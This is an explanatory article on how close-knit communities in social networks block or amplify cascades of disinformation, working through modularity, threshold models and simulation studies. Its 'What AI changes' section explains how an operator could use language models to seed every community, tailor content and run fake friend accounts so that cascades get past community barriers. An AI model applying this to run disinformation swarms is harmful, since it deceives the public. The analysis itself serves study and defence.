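# Community Structure and the Spread of AI-Generated Disinformation on Social Networks

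## What the question means

Community structure is the tendency of a social network to divide into groups whose members have more ties to one another than to everybody else. Disinformation is false or misleading content that somebody spreads with intent to deceive ("misinformation" covers falsehoods whatever the intent). Since the 2000s, researchers have used mathematical models to study how such groups affect the spread of news, rumours and behaviour. They have found that a group whose members mostly know one another can stop a falsehood that arrives from outside, but can also give one that starts inside it the foothold it needs to reach everyone else. Both results date from a time when people wrote the falsehoods. Language models now write them at very low cost and tailor them to each audience, and how much of the older theory still holds is an open question.

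### Communities, bridges and modularity

In this field, a social network is a set of accounts and the ties between them. A tie can be two-way, like a friendship, or one-way, like a follow, but the simplest models treat every tie as two-way. Two accounts with a tie between them are called neighbours, regardless of where their owners live.

A community is a set of accounts with more ties among themselves than to the rest of the network. Fortunato and Newman (2022), in *20 years of network community detection*, concede that the task of finding communities is "not very well posed", since many divisions can fit the same loose definition. Their map of Facebook friendships shows the groups one algorithm found, but another algorithm might have drawn the borders elsewhere. People also belong to several communities at once (a family, a workplace, a football club), while most methods put each account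 in only one. So when a study reports that a falsehood stayed inside a community, the researchers have partly chosen where that community's border lies.

A bridge is a tie that joins two communities, and the mixing share, written μ, is the fraction of all ties that are bridges. A low μ means strong communities. *Optimal Network Modularity for Information Diffusion* (Nematzadeh, Ferrara and colleagues, 2014) varies μ in a simulated population split into two equal halves. The model places a share 1 − μ of the ties at random within the halves and the rest between them. At μ = 1/2, a tie is as likely to connect the two halves as to stay within one, so the communities have disappeared.

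Counting bridges is a poor way to find communities in the first place. As Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, points out, anyone can get the number of bridges down to zero by putting every account in one group, which is no help at all. His remedy is to ask whether a division has fewer bridges than chance would produce. Modularity, written Q, is the score that does this. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it as a sum over the communities:

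Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

Here L is the number of ties in the whole network, l is the number of ties inside one community, and d is the sum of its members' individual tie counts. The first term is the fraction of all ties that fall inside the community. The second is the fraction expected to fall there if every account kept its number of ties but they were connected at random.

A network of eight people is small enough to work by hand. Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev are all friends with one another, as are Eli, Fay, Gus and Hana, so each community has six internal ties. Dev and Eli are also friends, and that thirteenth tie is the only bridge between the communities, so μ = 1/13, or about 0.08. Each community has l = 6, and because three members have three ties and one has four, d = 13. Each therefore contributes 6/13 − (13/26)², or about 0.21, giving a total Q of about 0.42. Putting all eight people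 in one group gives a Q of exactly zero. Splitting both communities, with Ana, Ben, Eli and Fay in one group and the other four in another, gives about −0.19.

Fortunato and Barthélemy's rule of thumb is that a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 usually indicates real communities. But Q depends on the size of the network, and choosing the division with the highest Q can miss small groups in a large one. Their example is a ring of 30 groups of five, in which all the members of a group are tied to one another and a single tie connects each group to the next. The obvious division into 30 groups scores 0.876, but merging the groups in pairs, which is plainly wrong, scores 0.888. They calculate that the method can overlook groups with fewer than about √(L/2) internal ties, where L is the total number of ties in the network, even when the groups are as cleanly separated as a connected network allows. Groups with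 more ties to the outside can be overlooked at much larger sizes. In a network of two million ties, √(L/2) is 1,000, so a circle of 45 people who all know one another (990 ties) could be merged with a neighboring group. The communities this method finds on a platform may therefore be much larger than the circles in which people hear things from friends.

### Cascades, simple and complex

A cascade is a chain of shares, each prompted by earlier ones. It begins with seeds, which are accounts that share the content without prompting from neighbours. Its later spread depends on how people respond to what their neighbours do, and two main families of models describe that response.

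In a simple contagion, such as a cold, one exposure can be enough for transmission, and each exposure acts independently. If a single exposure has probability P of causing transmission, then E exposures have probability 1 − (1 − P)^E. At P = 0.1, ten exposures raise the chance to about 65%, even if all ten come from the same person.

A complex contagion needs reinforcement from several neighbours. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy insist that the number of sources matters, so ten messages from one friend count as one source. A football result is a simple contagion because people pass it on after hearing it from one person, while joining a risky protest is a complex one. Falsehoods could be either. Centola and Macy class a catchy rumour that people repeat on first hearing as a simple contagion, but they suggest that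 people may want to hear a bizarre urban legend from several others before repeating it.

Models of complex contagion usually assign each person a threshold, q, the fraction of neighbours who must share before that person does. Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, derive it from a game in which people gain by matching their neighbours. Two neighbours each get a payoff of a if both adopt the new behaviour, and b if both keep the old one. Switching is at least as good as not switching once the fraction of neighbours who have switched reaches q = b/(a + b), which is 2/5 when a = 3 and b = 2.

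Suppose Ana and Ben are the seeds. If the content is a simple contagion and everyone who sees it shares it, Carla and Dev share it at the first step, Eli at the second, and Fay, Gus and Hana at the third, so it reaches all eight people. If everyone instead has a threshold of 2/5, Carla and Dev still share it at the first step, because two of Carla's three neighbours and two of Dev's four are already sharing it. Eli then sees Dev's post but doesn't share it, because Dev is only one of Eli's four neighbours, and 1/4 is less than 2/5. The cascade stops at the bridge, and Fay, Gus and Hana never see the post. Easley and Kleinberg prove that, under this rule, only a sufficiently inward-looking group can stop a cascade.

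Some models set the threshold as a number of neighbours instead ("two friends"), which gives the same outcome here. The choice matters for people with more neighbours, because silent neighbours weigh against sharing only under a fraction rule. With a threshold of 1/8, a person with 48 neighbours shares only after six of them have. Centola and Macy think the credibility of an urban legend may follow a number rule, in which case having many sensible friends who never mention the story doesn't protect a person.

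### Two meanings of "well-connected"

People often call a community well-connected, which may mean that its members have many ties to one another or that they have many ties to other groups. The two meanings lead to opposite predictions about whether a complex contagion from outside will spread into the community.

Suppose a ninth person joins the second group and befriends all four members. This adds connections inside the group, but Dev is now the only sharer among Eli's five neighbours, so the fraction falls from 1/4 to 1/5 and Eli is further from sharing. If Eli befriends Carla instead, the group gains a connection to the outside. Two of Eli's five neighbours are then sharing, which is exactly the 2/5 needed, so Eli shares too. The cascade stops there because Fay, Gus and Hana each see one sharer among three neighbours. It takes one more bridge, say between Dev and Fay, to bring in Fay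 and then the other two. With three bridges, μ rises to 0.2 and Q falls to 0.30. Centola and Macy also find that three ties are needed when people are arranged in a ring and each need two sources. Two ties win over the first person in a new neighbourhood, and a third helps win over the next.

With a simple contagion, the ninth friend would not have kept anything out, because one bridge is enough. This is why the sociologist Mark Granovetter could argue in 1973 that casual acquaintances, who tend to link distant circles, are the best carriers of "whatever is to be diffused". Centola and Macy's paper is a reply to that claim, but its conclusion also has a limit. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reports that far-reaching ties speed up complex contagions as well once there is some randomness in who adopts. The two kinds of connection differ most when people stick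 strictly to their thresholds, which real people presumably do not.

"Close-knit" is the safer word for a community with many ties inside it. For the other meaning it is clearer to speak of bridges.

### Exposure, sharing, belief and speed

"Spread" is as ambiguous as "well-connected". Studies use it for at least four outcomes: how many people see a piece of content, how many share it, how many believe it, and how fast any of these happens.

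Eli saw the post but did not share it, so a study would record that the falsehood crossed into the second community if it counted views, but not if it counted shares. Researchers long ago found a gap between hearing of something and acting on it. Easley and Kleinberg describe a classic study of Iowa farmers, most of whom first learned of hybrid seed corn from salesmen but were first convinced to plant it by their neighbours' experience.

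Sharing an item does not show that a person believes it either. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) models each item as having a quality, which includes whether it is true, and a separate "fitness", the likelihood that people pass it on. False items can have low quality and high fitness. The paper cites experiments suggesting that most people do not want to spread misinformation, but that other motives distract them from accuracy when they share. If that is right, share counts overstate how many people a falsehood has convinced.

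Exposure to disinformation can also be large without changing beliefs much. In 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed operation, ran a campaign on Twitter. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) notes that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content and that research detected no effect on opinions or turnout. It adds that the agency also wanted to sow distrust, so the campaign may not have failed by the agency's own standards.

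Disinformation can spread at different speeds even when its final reach is the same, and the speed determines whether a correction arrives in time. *Network Modularity Controls the Speed of Information Diffusion* (2019) reports simulations of a threshold model in which spread is fastest at an intermediate modularity and slows as modularity rises or falls from there. The modularity that gives the fastest spread depends on the number of seeds and on the cascade size used as the endpoint for timing. Two researchers who choose different endpoints could therefore both be right while disagreeing about which network is the most dangerous.

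### What AI changes

In these models, AI can change the number of seeds an operator can afford, the threshold of each audience, and the number of apparent neighbours who share. Changing any one of them is enough to restart the cascade that stopped at Eli.

The operator could plant a seed in the second group. If Fay shares from the start, Eli sees two sharers among four neighbours and shares too, and Gus and Hana follow. The operator could also rewrite the post to suit this group, so that their threshold drops from 2/5 to 1/4. Dev's post is then enough to persuade Eli, and Eli's is enough to persuade the rest. Or the operator could run a fake account that both Eli and Fay take for a friend. Eli then sees two sharers among five neighbours, which just meets the threshold. Fay next sees two among four and shares, and Gus and Hana follow. The fake account is also a seed, but it would achieve nothing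 if nobody followed it. It is useful because it belongs to two people's circles and passes for an independent source in both.

Propagandists could do all of this before language models existed, but it took a great deal of human labour. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the labour required is falling sharply. They say a single operator could run thousands of AI personas, tailor messages to each community's beliefs and cultural cues, and use posts and likes to make it look as if most people agree. They call such a coordinated set of accounts a malicious AI swarm, and they say the harms depend on how platforms rank and moderate content. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes the full capabilities as still emerging. It predicts that the nearer threat will combine AI, which supplies scale, with people, who supply local knowledge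 and credibility.

A model can test how much each quantity matters. Lou and colleagues varied two closely related quantities: infiltration, which is how readily human users follow the fake accounts, and deception, which is how much more shareable the fake accounts' content is than its quality warrants. Infiltration did more damage. Once it passed about 1%, the average quality of what circulated fell abruptly, and after that greater deception made little further difference. Their simulated network has hubs and tight triangles of friends, but no parameter for the strength of communities, so it doesn't show whether close-knit groups would have reduced the damage.

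There are four main positions on the larger question. The first is that communities keep falsehoods from spreading, because people in a close-knit group hear a falsehood from too few outsiders to start sharing it. The second is that communities help falsehoods spread, because one that starts inside a close-knit group gets the reinforcement it needs there and can then reach other groups through a modest number of connections. The third is that AI gets around community boundaries by planting falsehoods in every group at once and tailoring content and accounts that look like friends to each group. The fourth is that demand and feed ranking matter more than community structure or AI, because what people want to read and what a platform's algorithm shows them largely determine what they see and share.

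## The case that close-knit communities stop cascades

A mathematical proof supports the view that close-knit communities stop falsehoods from spreading. Suppose people share a story only once a fixed fraction of their neighbours have shared it. If every member of a group has a large enough proportion of their ties inside it, the group will never share a story that starts elsewhere, however many outsiders do. Conversely, whenever a cascade stalls, the people who never shared the story form such a group. Morris (2000) worked this out for an infinite population in *Contagion*, and Easley and Kleinberg present a version for finite networks.

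### Where the threshold comes from

In Morris's model, people gain by doing what their neighbours do, but each person has to take the same action towards all of them. Otherwise the network would hardly matter, because people could share a story only with friends who also share it. A public post comes close to meeting this restriction, since all of a person's followers can see it.

With payoffs of a for matching a neighbour who shares, b for matching one who keeps quiet, and nothing for a mismatch, take a person with d neighbours, of whom a fraction p are sharing. Sharing earns a from each of the pd sharers, and keeping quiet earns b from each of the (1 − p)d others, so sharing is at least as good when

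pda ≥ (1 − p)db

The number of neighbours, d, cancels, and the condition becomes p ≥ q, where the threshold q is b/(a + b). If a = 3 and b = 2, then q = 2/5. A person with five neighbours, two of whom share, is exactly at this threshold and earns 6 from either sharing or keeping quiet. In the model, people share when the payoffs are tied.

Morris also allows nonzero payoffs when neighbours make different choices. The threshold q is then the loss from sharing beside a quiet neighbour, divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from keeping quiet beside a sharer. People who dread sharing a story their friends reject therefore have high thresholds.

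The people in this model respond to what their neighbours are doing now, without guessing what those neighbours will do next. Once they start sharing, they never stop, because the number of sharers around them can only grow.

### The theorem and its proof

Each member of a cluster has some fraction of their neighbours inside it, and the cluster's density, written ρ, is the smallest of these fractions. In the eight-person network, Fay, Gus and Hana have all their neighbours inside their group and Eli has three out of four, so the group's density is 3/4.

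The theorem applies to any set of seeds in a network where everyone else has the threshold q. The cascade stops before reaching everyone if and only if the non-seeds include a cluster of density greater than 1 − q.

To prove that such a cluster stops the cascade, suppose that some members eventually share. Let Vera be the first, or one of the first if several share at the same step. No member shared before her, so any neighbours who had already shared are outside the cluster. But more than a 1 − q fraction of her neighbours are inside it, which leaves less than a q fraction outside. She is therefore below her threshold and would not share, which contradicts the supposition. So nobody in the cluster ever shares.

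Nothing else can stop a cascade. When a cascade stalls, the people who are still quiet form a set S. No member of S has shared, so for each of them, less than a fraction q of their neighbours are sharing and more than a fraction 1 − q are quiet. Those quiet neighbours also belong to S, so S is a cluster of density greater than 1 − q. It contains no seeds, because seeds share from the start.

The theorem explains what happened to Eli's group. At q = 2/5, a cluster needs a density above 3/5 to block a cascade, and the group's density of 3/4 was enough. After Eli befriended Carla, only three of Eli's five neighbours were in the group, exactly 3/5, so the group could no longer block the cascade. Fay, Gus and Hana still formed a cluster of density 2/3 without Eli, so the cascade stopped before reaching them. The bridge between Dev and Fay left only half of Fay's neighbours in that smaller cluster,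 and no blocking cluster remained.

A community's density depends on the member with the smallest share of ties inside it, whereas modularity is a total over the whole network, so one can be high while the other is low. Morris gives the example of people standing in a line, each tied to the person on either side. A long stretch of the line has only two ties to people outside it, but its density is 1/2, because the person at each end has one of their two neighbours outside. A high modularity score therefore doesn't show that a community can block a cascade.

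The second half of the theorem is also weaker than it sounds. The people in S need not have much in common, because two separate clusters together also count as a cluster. If q is 0.9, each member needs only a little over a tenth of their neighbours to be in S, so almost any set of acquaintances qualifies. A cluster always blocks a cascade that stalls, but that cluster may not be a community in the usual sense.

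### How far a few seeds can get

Morris studies a related quantity, the contagion threshold, which is the highest threshold at which a finite number of seeds can win over an infinite population. He proves that it is never above 1/2 in any network.

The proof relies on the number of ties between sharers and non-sharers. If q is above 1/2, every new sharer has more neighbours who already share than neighbours who don't. When that person starts sharing, their ties to existing sharers are removed from the count and their ties to non-sharers are added, so the count falls by at least one. A finite set of seeds starts with a finite count, and the count can't fall below zero, so the cascade must stop. The same argument limits the size of cascades in finite networks. Ten seeds with 20 neighbours each start with at most 200 such ties, so they can win over at most 200 other people, even on a platform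 with a billion users.

Communities can lower the contagion threshold far below 1/2. In another of Morris's examples, the population is divided into regions of m people who all know one another, and each person also knows one person in each of the two adjacent regions. Everyone has m + 1 neighbours, and the contagion threshold is 1/(m + 1). With regions of 49 people, the threshold is 1/50, so a story can spread from region to region only if people will share it after seeing just one of their 50 neighbours do so.

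Communities are protected from cascades by the sharp drop in ties at their borders, not by closeness alone. Morris shows that the contagion threshold comes close to 1/2, the highest possible value, when people's circles overlap heavily and evenly, as on a large grid where each person knows everyone within a certain distance. Friends of friends are often friends there too, but each circle shades into the next without a boundary, so the sharers at the edge of the cascade can jointly persuade the people just beyond it.

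### A network of 17 people

Easley and Kleinberg illustrate the theorem with a network of 17 numbered people, again with a = 3 and b = 2. Persons 7 and 8 are the seeds. Persons 5 and 10 share at the first step, 4 and 9 at the second, and 6 at the third. The cascade then stops, with seven people sharing and ten not sharing.

Culotta's course notes, *Cascades II*, list the ties that produce this sequence. Person 5 has three neighbours, two of whom are the seeds. Person 4 knows 5, 6 and 7. At first only one of these three is sharing, which is below 2/5, but once person 5 joins, the fraction rises to 2/3. Person 6 knows 2, 4 and 9, and shares after 4 and 9 do. Person 2 knows 1, 3 and 6, but only person 6 is sharing, so the fraction never exceeds 1/3. Persons 1 and 3 have no sharing neighbours.

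Persons 1, 2 and 3 form a cluster of density 2/3, and so do persons 11 to 17. Because 2/3 is greater than 3/5, the cascade cannot enter either cluster. Five of the ten holdouts still see the story, as Eli did, because person 2 and persons 11 to 14 each have a neighbour who shares it.

### People with different thresholds

The proof still holds when some people are harder to persuade than others. Easley and Kleinberg give each person v their own pair of payoffs, and so their own threshold q_v. A blocking cluster is then a set of people in which each member v has more than a 1 − q_v fraction of their neighbours inside the set. Both halves of the proof work as before, with q_v in place of q.

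One gullible member does not necessarily cause a falsehood to spread through a group. Suppose Eli's threshold is only 1/4 while everyone else's stays at 2/5. Eli shares after seeing Dev's post, but Fay, Gus and Hana each see one sharer among three neighbours and do not share. If Fay's threshold is 1/3, however, she shares after Eli does, and then Gus and Hana see two sharers among three neighbours and share too.

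A community's average threshold (the number of sharers a member needs to see before joining in) is a poor guide to whether the community will resist a cascade. *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) compares two groups of ten people who all watch one another, both with an average threshold of 4.5. In the first group, the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, so each new sharer sets off the next until all ten have joined. In the second, five people have a threshold of 0 and five have a threshold of 9, so the cascade stops at five.

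Harris and Topaz study misconduct inside institutions, but their mathematics applies to any threshold cascade, including one in which some neighbours count for more than others. They also give a test for whether a network can withstand any k seeds, wherever they are. For each person, they add up the k strongest influences that other people have on them. If every person's total is below their threshold, no set of k seeds can persuade anyone; otherwise, some set can.

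In the eight-person network, everyone has three or four neighbours of equal weight, so a single seed supplies at most 1/3 of the influence on anyone, which is below the 2/5 threshold. Two seeds supply at least half of the influence on anyone who knows both. The network can therefore withstand any single seed, even one inside a group, but not every pair. Withstanding a seed in this sense is a stricter standard than the one in the blocking-cluster theorem, because a network fails if even one extra person shares.

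### Why a single long tie carries news and little else

Easley and Kleinberg describe a close-knit community of six people in which two members, w and x, start a new behaviour that others adopt once at least half of the people they know have. The rest of the community soon follows. Person w also has one friend in each of two other communities. Both friends learn of the behaviour from w but do not adopt it, because most of the people they know have not. Bridges like these between communities are very good at spreading awareness but poor at spreading anything that people hesitate to do alone.

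Centola and Macy list four reasons people may hesitate: an action may pay off only if others join in, a claim may seem credible only after several people have confirmed it, a practice may look illegitimate until friends accept it, and excitement may build only in a crowd. Credibility is the most relevant to a falsehood. A story looks less like one person's invention when several people tell it, and Centola and Macy expect people to want more confirmation when it comes from a distant acquaintance, which would make bridges weaker still. Whether online falsehoods need such confirmation is a separate empirical question.

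The paper's main idea is that bridges have a width, which is the number of ties they contain. If each person needs *a* sources, the first convert in a new neighbourhood needs *a* ties, the next needs *a* − 1, and so on down to one. The total is *a*(*a* + 1)/2, which gives the three ties needed on a ring when people need two sources, six when they need three, and ten when they need four. Such bridges rarely form by accident. Centola and Macy put the chance that three randomly placed ties will make one at close to zero, even on a ring of 16 people.

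They also ran simulations with 40,000 people on a grid, each tied to the eight around them, and replaced a growing share of those ties with ties to random people. When people needed only one source, every increase in the share of random ties sped up the cascade. When they needed two, a few random ties made no difference and a moderate number helped. Once random ties passed roughly 10% of the total, cascades that had been reaching at least 99% of the population reached less than 1%. When people needed three sources, cascades collapsed at about 3%. The random ties were too scattered to reinforce one another, and they had replaced local ties that did.

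Random ties still failed to help when Centola and Macy gave 5,000 of the 40,000 people enough influence to persuade any neighbour on their own. This was partly because they kept average influence constant by making everyone else less persuasive. When they made random acquaintances count for half as much as close friends, even a story that needed only one close friend to spread started to behave like a complex contagion.

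### Centola's online experiment

In 2007 Centola and Macy knew of no study that had directly tested whether complex contagions need wide bridges. *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010), the experiment that came closest, recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each of them anonymous "health buddies". The behaviour it tracked was registering for a health forum that nobody outside the study could find or join. Participants could not write to their buddies, but whenever a participant registered, their buddies received an email inviting them to do the same.

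Centola randomly assigned participants to either a clustered network, where a person's buddies tended to be buddies of one another, or a random network, where they did not. He ran six pairs of these networks, with 98, 128 or 144 people in each network. Everyone in both networks of a pair had the same number of buddies, either six or eight. Each network started with a single seed and ran for three weeks.

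On average, 53.77% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38.26% in the random ones, and the behaviour spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. *Spreading Behavior Online*, a page from Centola's laboratory, adds that the clustered network reached a larger share of people in every trial. A second email made people significantly more likely to register. A third raised the likelihood again by a smaller amount, and further emails had no significant effect, perhaps because so few people received that many. Repeated emails also made people more likely to return to the forum after registering. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one email ever returned, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three.

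Centola's experiment is good evidence that people respond to reinforcement from several sources, the mechanism that the containment view relies on. But it does not show containment, because his clustered networks were lattices of overlapping circles, like Morris's grids, with no borders for the behaviour to cross. Clustering helped the behaviour spread in these networks. The experiment also counts against a strict threshold under which everyone needs at least two emails before registering. Each network began with one seed, so the first people to register must have done so after a single email.

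Joining a free forum is also much easier than taking up a demanding habit such as a diet. Centola expects people to need more reinforcement for harder behaviours, and expects real friendships to strengthen the effect of clustering, but he did not test either prediction. Sharing a false story may be more like joining the forum than starting a diet.

### How scarce bridges slow a simple contagion

Communities slow a story somewhat even when one exposure is enough to spread it. A story that spreads this way, as a simple contagion, can cross any bridge between communities, but it may take longer to cross when there are few bridges. Suppose each bridge has a 0.1 probability of carrying the story across on each day that the post stays visible. The average wait is then ten days with one bridge and about two and a half with five. Inside a close-knit group, many exposures also go to people who have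 already shared the story, which slows it further.

Morris uses the American population of the 1960s, about 200 million people with roughly 500 acquaintances each, to show how much overlap between acquaintances can increase the distance between people. If nobody's acquaintances overlapped, more than half the population would be within three steps of any given person. If people instead stood in a circle and knew only the 250 people on each side, two people would typically be 200,000 steps apart, though news would still eventually reach the far side of the circle.

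A few long ties are enough to undo this. In Centola and Macy's simulations of simple contagion, cascades ran almost as fast as in a fully random network when fewer than a tenth of the ties were random. Communities can therefore delay a simple contagion for long only when bridges are very scarce, and they can stop it altogether only by chance. If the post in the example above stays visible for a single day, a lone bridge fails to carry it nine times out of ten.

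### The assumptions behind the theorem

The blocking-cluster theorem is proven, so any dispute is about whether its assumptions hold. One assumption is that thresholds are sharp, meaning that people below the threshold never share and people at or above it always do. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, replace this rule with two probabilities. Each exposure has a low probability of persuading a person until they have met a set number of sharers, and a higher probability after that. For most combinations of the two probabilities, random networks spread a behaviour at least as far as clustered ones. Even under the conditions that most favour clustering, clustered networks spread it further by a 5% margin in only 22% of combinations, mainly those close to a sharp threshold.

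Wan and colleagues compare rings with random networks, not communities with borders, but a small chance of sharing below the threshold also weakens a blocking cluster. If 20 members each see one outsider's post and each has a 5% chance of sharing it anyway, the chance that at least one does is 64%. That member's friends in the cluster then have a friend who has shared it. Centola and Macy tested a probabilistic rule and found that random ties still hindered spread, but in their version people could also stop sharing. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* reaches the opposite conclusion. If members sometimes share below their threshold, a blocking cluster delays a falsehood but may not keep it out, given enough time and contact.

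The theorem also assumes a fixed network. Centola's participants could not add buddies, but platform users constantly follow and unfollow accounts, possibly in response to the story itself. A member who follows a few outsiders can bring a cluster's density below 1 − q during a cascade, and one who unfollows outsiders can raise it. One-way ties are less of a problem, because the theorem still holds if "neighbours" means the people somebody pays attention to. Morris's ceiling of 1/2 no longer holds, however, because if everyone follows one celebrity and nobody else, that celebrity can win over the whole population at any threshold.

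A third assumption is that the cluster contains no seeds. Easley and Kleinberg show that a single seed inside can be enough to spread the cascade through the cluster, depending on who it is. In the 17-person network, winning over person 12 or 13 restarts the cascade and brings in everyone from 11 to 17, while winning over person 11 or 14 brings in nobody else. Morris considers an infinite population in which each member has a small independent chance of being a seed. On a grid where everyone has four neighbours, a result he cites suggests that the contagion threshold then rises from 1/4 to 1/2. In his example of close-knit regions, the threshold stays at 1/(m + 1) because some neighbouring regions contain no seeds and keep resisting. Scattered seeds help a cascade more in a population without community borders than in one with them, although a region that contains a seed is no longer guaranteed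 to stop it.

The sender must also be unable to change anybody's threshold, because even a small change can let the cascade through. In the same 17-person network, making the story more attractive by raising the payoff a from 3 to 4 lowers the threshold q from 2/5 to 1/3. A cluster then needs a density above 2/3 to block the cascade. Both clusters have a density of exactly 2/3, so all 17 people end up sharing the story.

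The theorem assumes that each neighbour is a real person with their own threshold. At q = 2/5, a member with seven friends inside the group and three outside is safe because the three outsiders make up less than two-fifths of the member's friends. But this calculation depends on how well the member knows who is behind those ten accounts.

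## The case that close-knit communities help falsehoods spread

The blocking-cluster theorem guarantees a community's protection only when all the seeds are outside it. If a falsehood starts inside, a few early sharers can supply much of what each member hears, because members mostly listen to one another. Once the whole community is sharing the story, outsiders can receive reinforcement through its bridges that the first few sharers could not provide.

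The eight-person network is big enough to show this. With Ana and Ben as seeds, the story spread through their group, and three bridges were enough to carry it to everyone. The groups can be mixed by rearranging the ties, without changing the total of 13, the thresholds of 2/5 or anyone's number of friends. Ana's friends are then Ben, Dev and Gus, and Ben's are Ana, Carla and Hana. Five of the 13 ties are now bridges, but nobody besides the seeds shares the story. Carla, Dev, Gus and Hana each know only one seed, and one friend out of three or four is below the threshold.

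### Two communities, with all the seeds in one

Nematzadeh and colleagues studied this trade-off in a population of 131,056 people split into two equal communities, where people had 20 ties on average and a threshold of 0.4. They put all the seeds in one community. The total number of ties is fixed, so every extra bridge replaces a tie inside a community. Raising the mixing share μ therefore helps the story reach the other community but weakens reinforcement in the one where it started.

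Let A be the fraction of the seeded community that ends up sharing, and B the same fraction for the other community. The simplest formula in the paper is a mean-field equation, which assumes that everyone faces the average conditions of their community:

A = s + (1 − s) Σₖ p(k) Σₘ C(k, m) xᵐ (1 − x)ᵏ⁻ᵐ

x = (1 − μ)A + μB

The first term, s, is the fraction of the community who are seeds, and 1 − s is the fraction who are not. The fraction of people with k ties is p(k), and x is the chance that a randomly chosen neighbour is sharing. A neighbour is in the same community with probability 1 − μ, where a fraction A share, and in the other with probability μ, where a fraction B share. The expression after the second Σ is the chance that exactly m of a person's k neighbours are sharing, where C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose those m. Summing it from the smallest m that meets the threshold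 up to k gives the chance that a person has enough neighbours who are sharing. The equation for B has the same form, with A and B swapped and no seeds.

To solve the equations, one starts with only the seeds sharing and feeds each answer back in until it stops changing. Suppose for simplicity that everyone has exactly 20 ties, so a person needs eight sharing neighbours, and that 17% of the whole population are seeds. The seeds are all in one community, so s is 0.34.

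At μ = 0.25, x starts at 0.75 × 0.34, or about 0.26, and 11% of the non-seeds have at least eight sharing neighbours. The fraction of the seeded community that shares rises from 34% to 41%, 51%, 69%, 93% and finally almost 100%. By then, a quarter of the average outsider's neighbours are sharing, and about 10% of outsiders have at least eight sharing neighbours. Once those outsiders join in, the fraction of outsiders who share climbs to 31%, then 84%, then nearly 100%.

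At μ = 0.1, the story spreads throughout the seeded community even more easily, but only about four in 10,000 outsiders have eight neighbours there, so it goes no further. At μ = 0.5, the communities have disappeared and the seeds are too spread out to persuade many people anywhere. The story reaches only 36% of the half that contains the seeds and 2% of the other half.

The mean-field equation exaggerates how easily a story goes global. One reason is that it lets a neighbour who needed a person's support count towards persuading that same person. The paper also uses a more careful approximation that removes this circularity, and its results closely match 1,000 simulations at each setting. Three patterns emerge:

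- With 10% of the population as seeds, the story barely spreads at any value of μ.
- With 13%, it can fill the seeded community if μ is low enough, but it never takes over the other one.
- With 17%, it takes over both communities for an intermediate range of μ, and fails to do so above or below that range.

A global cascade needs the fewest seeds when μ is about 0.22. More seeds allow a global cascade over a wider range of μ. With enough seeds, the story would spread even in a population without communities, and extra bridges would no longer hinder it.

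These seed groups are large. Seventeen per cent of this population is about 22,000 people, a third of their community. In an isolated community, the average member would start with almost seven sharing neighbours and need only one or two more. The model therefore describes a falsehood that already has a sizeable following.

The pattern also appears when the seeds are scattered. In *Optimal modularity in complex contagion*, Nematzadeh, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) placed seeds at random across 160 communities of 160 people each, and an intermediate μ still gave the widest reach. By chance, some communities received more seeds. The contagion spread through those communities first, and they then helped to persuade the rest. When every community had exactly the same number of seeds, μ made no difference to the final reach. This matters for an operator who can seed every community at once.

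In another set of simulations, the 2018 team kept the average seed fraction at 0.19 and varied how unequally the communities shared the seeds. Cascades were largest at a moderate level of inequality. When a few communities had most of the seeds, the cascade filled those communities but could not spread to the ones that had hardly any.

### Why a community can both block and amplify

The two results are compatible because a community's internal ties can both keep outside stories out and spread stories that start inside. Suppose each member has 20 neighbours, 16 of them in the community, and shares a story only after at least eight neighbours have. If everyone outside the community shares a story, each member sees only four sharers, so no one inside shares it. But if half the members, spread evenly through the community, share it at the start, every other member sees eight sharers and shares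 it too.

If only 13 of each member's 20 neighbours are inside the community, it can still block a story from outside, because seven outside neighbours are too few to get a member to share it. But the community is harder to win over from within, since about 62% of each member's inside neighbours would have to be seeds. A more inward-looking community therefore has a greater margin of safety against outsiders, but fewer insiders are needed to win it over.

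Törnberg (2018), in *Echo chambers and viral misinformation*, makes a similar point about Easley and Kleinberg's theorem. The theorem concerns cascades that start outside a cluster, and it defines a cascade as complete only if everyone joins. A falsehood can therefore start inside a cluster and spread to most of a population without contradicting the theorem. Törnberg also lists equal numbers of neighbours among the theorem's assumptions, but the proof does not need it.

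In the two-community model, the story enters the outsiders' community at μ = 0.25, even though three-quarters of the average outsider's ties are inside that community. This happens because ties fall at random, so while the average outsider has five bridges, about one in ten has eight or more. These people share first, and each new sharer leaves their friends less protected. At μ = 0.1, such people are so rare that the rest of the community remains a blocking cluster. If every member had exactly five bridges and 15 ties inside, the community would block the story completely even at μ = 0.25.

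### When communities speed up a cascade

Bridges affect how fast a story spreads as well as how far. *Optimal modularity in complex contagion* reports that cascades are slower near both ends of the range of μ that allows global spread. Near the low end, bridges are scarce and the story takes a long time to cross them, while near the high end it takes a long time to build up in the community where it began.

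*Network Modularity Controls the Speed of Information Diffusion* measures how community structure affects the speed of spread in a population of 100,000, with an average of ten ties per person, an adoption threshold of 0.35 and 10% of people as seeds. The story spread widely through both communities when μ, the share of ties between communities, was between 0.13 and 0.24, and it spread fastest at 0.17. At 0.13, the story had barely started spreading in the second community by the time it had finished in the first. At 0.21, it finished in both at almost the same time, but later than at 0.17, because the first community had too few internal ties. When 20% of the population were seeds, the story spread fastest in the network with no communities.

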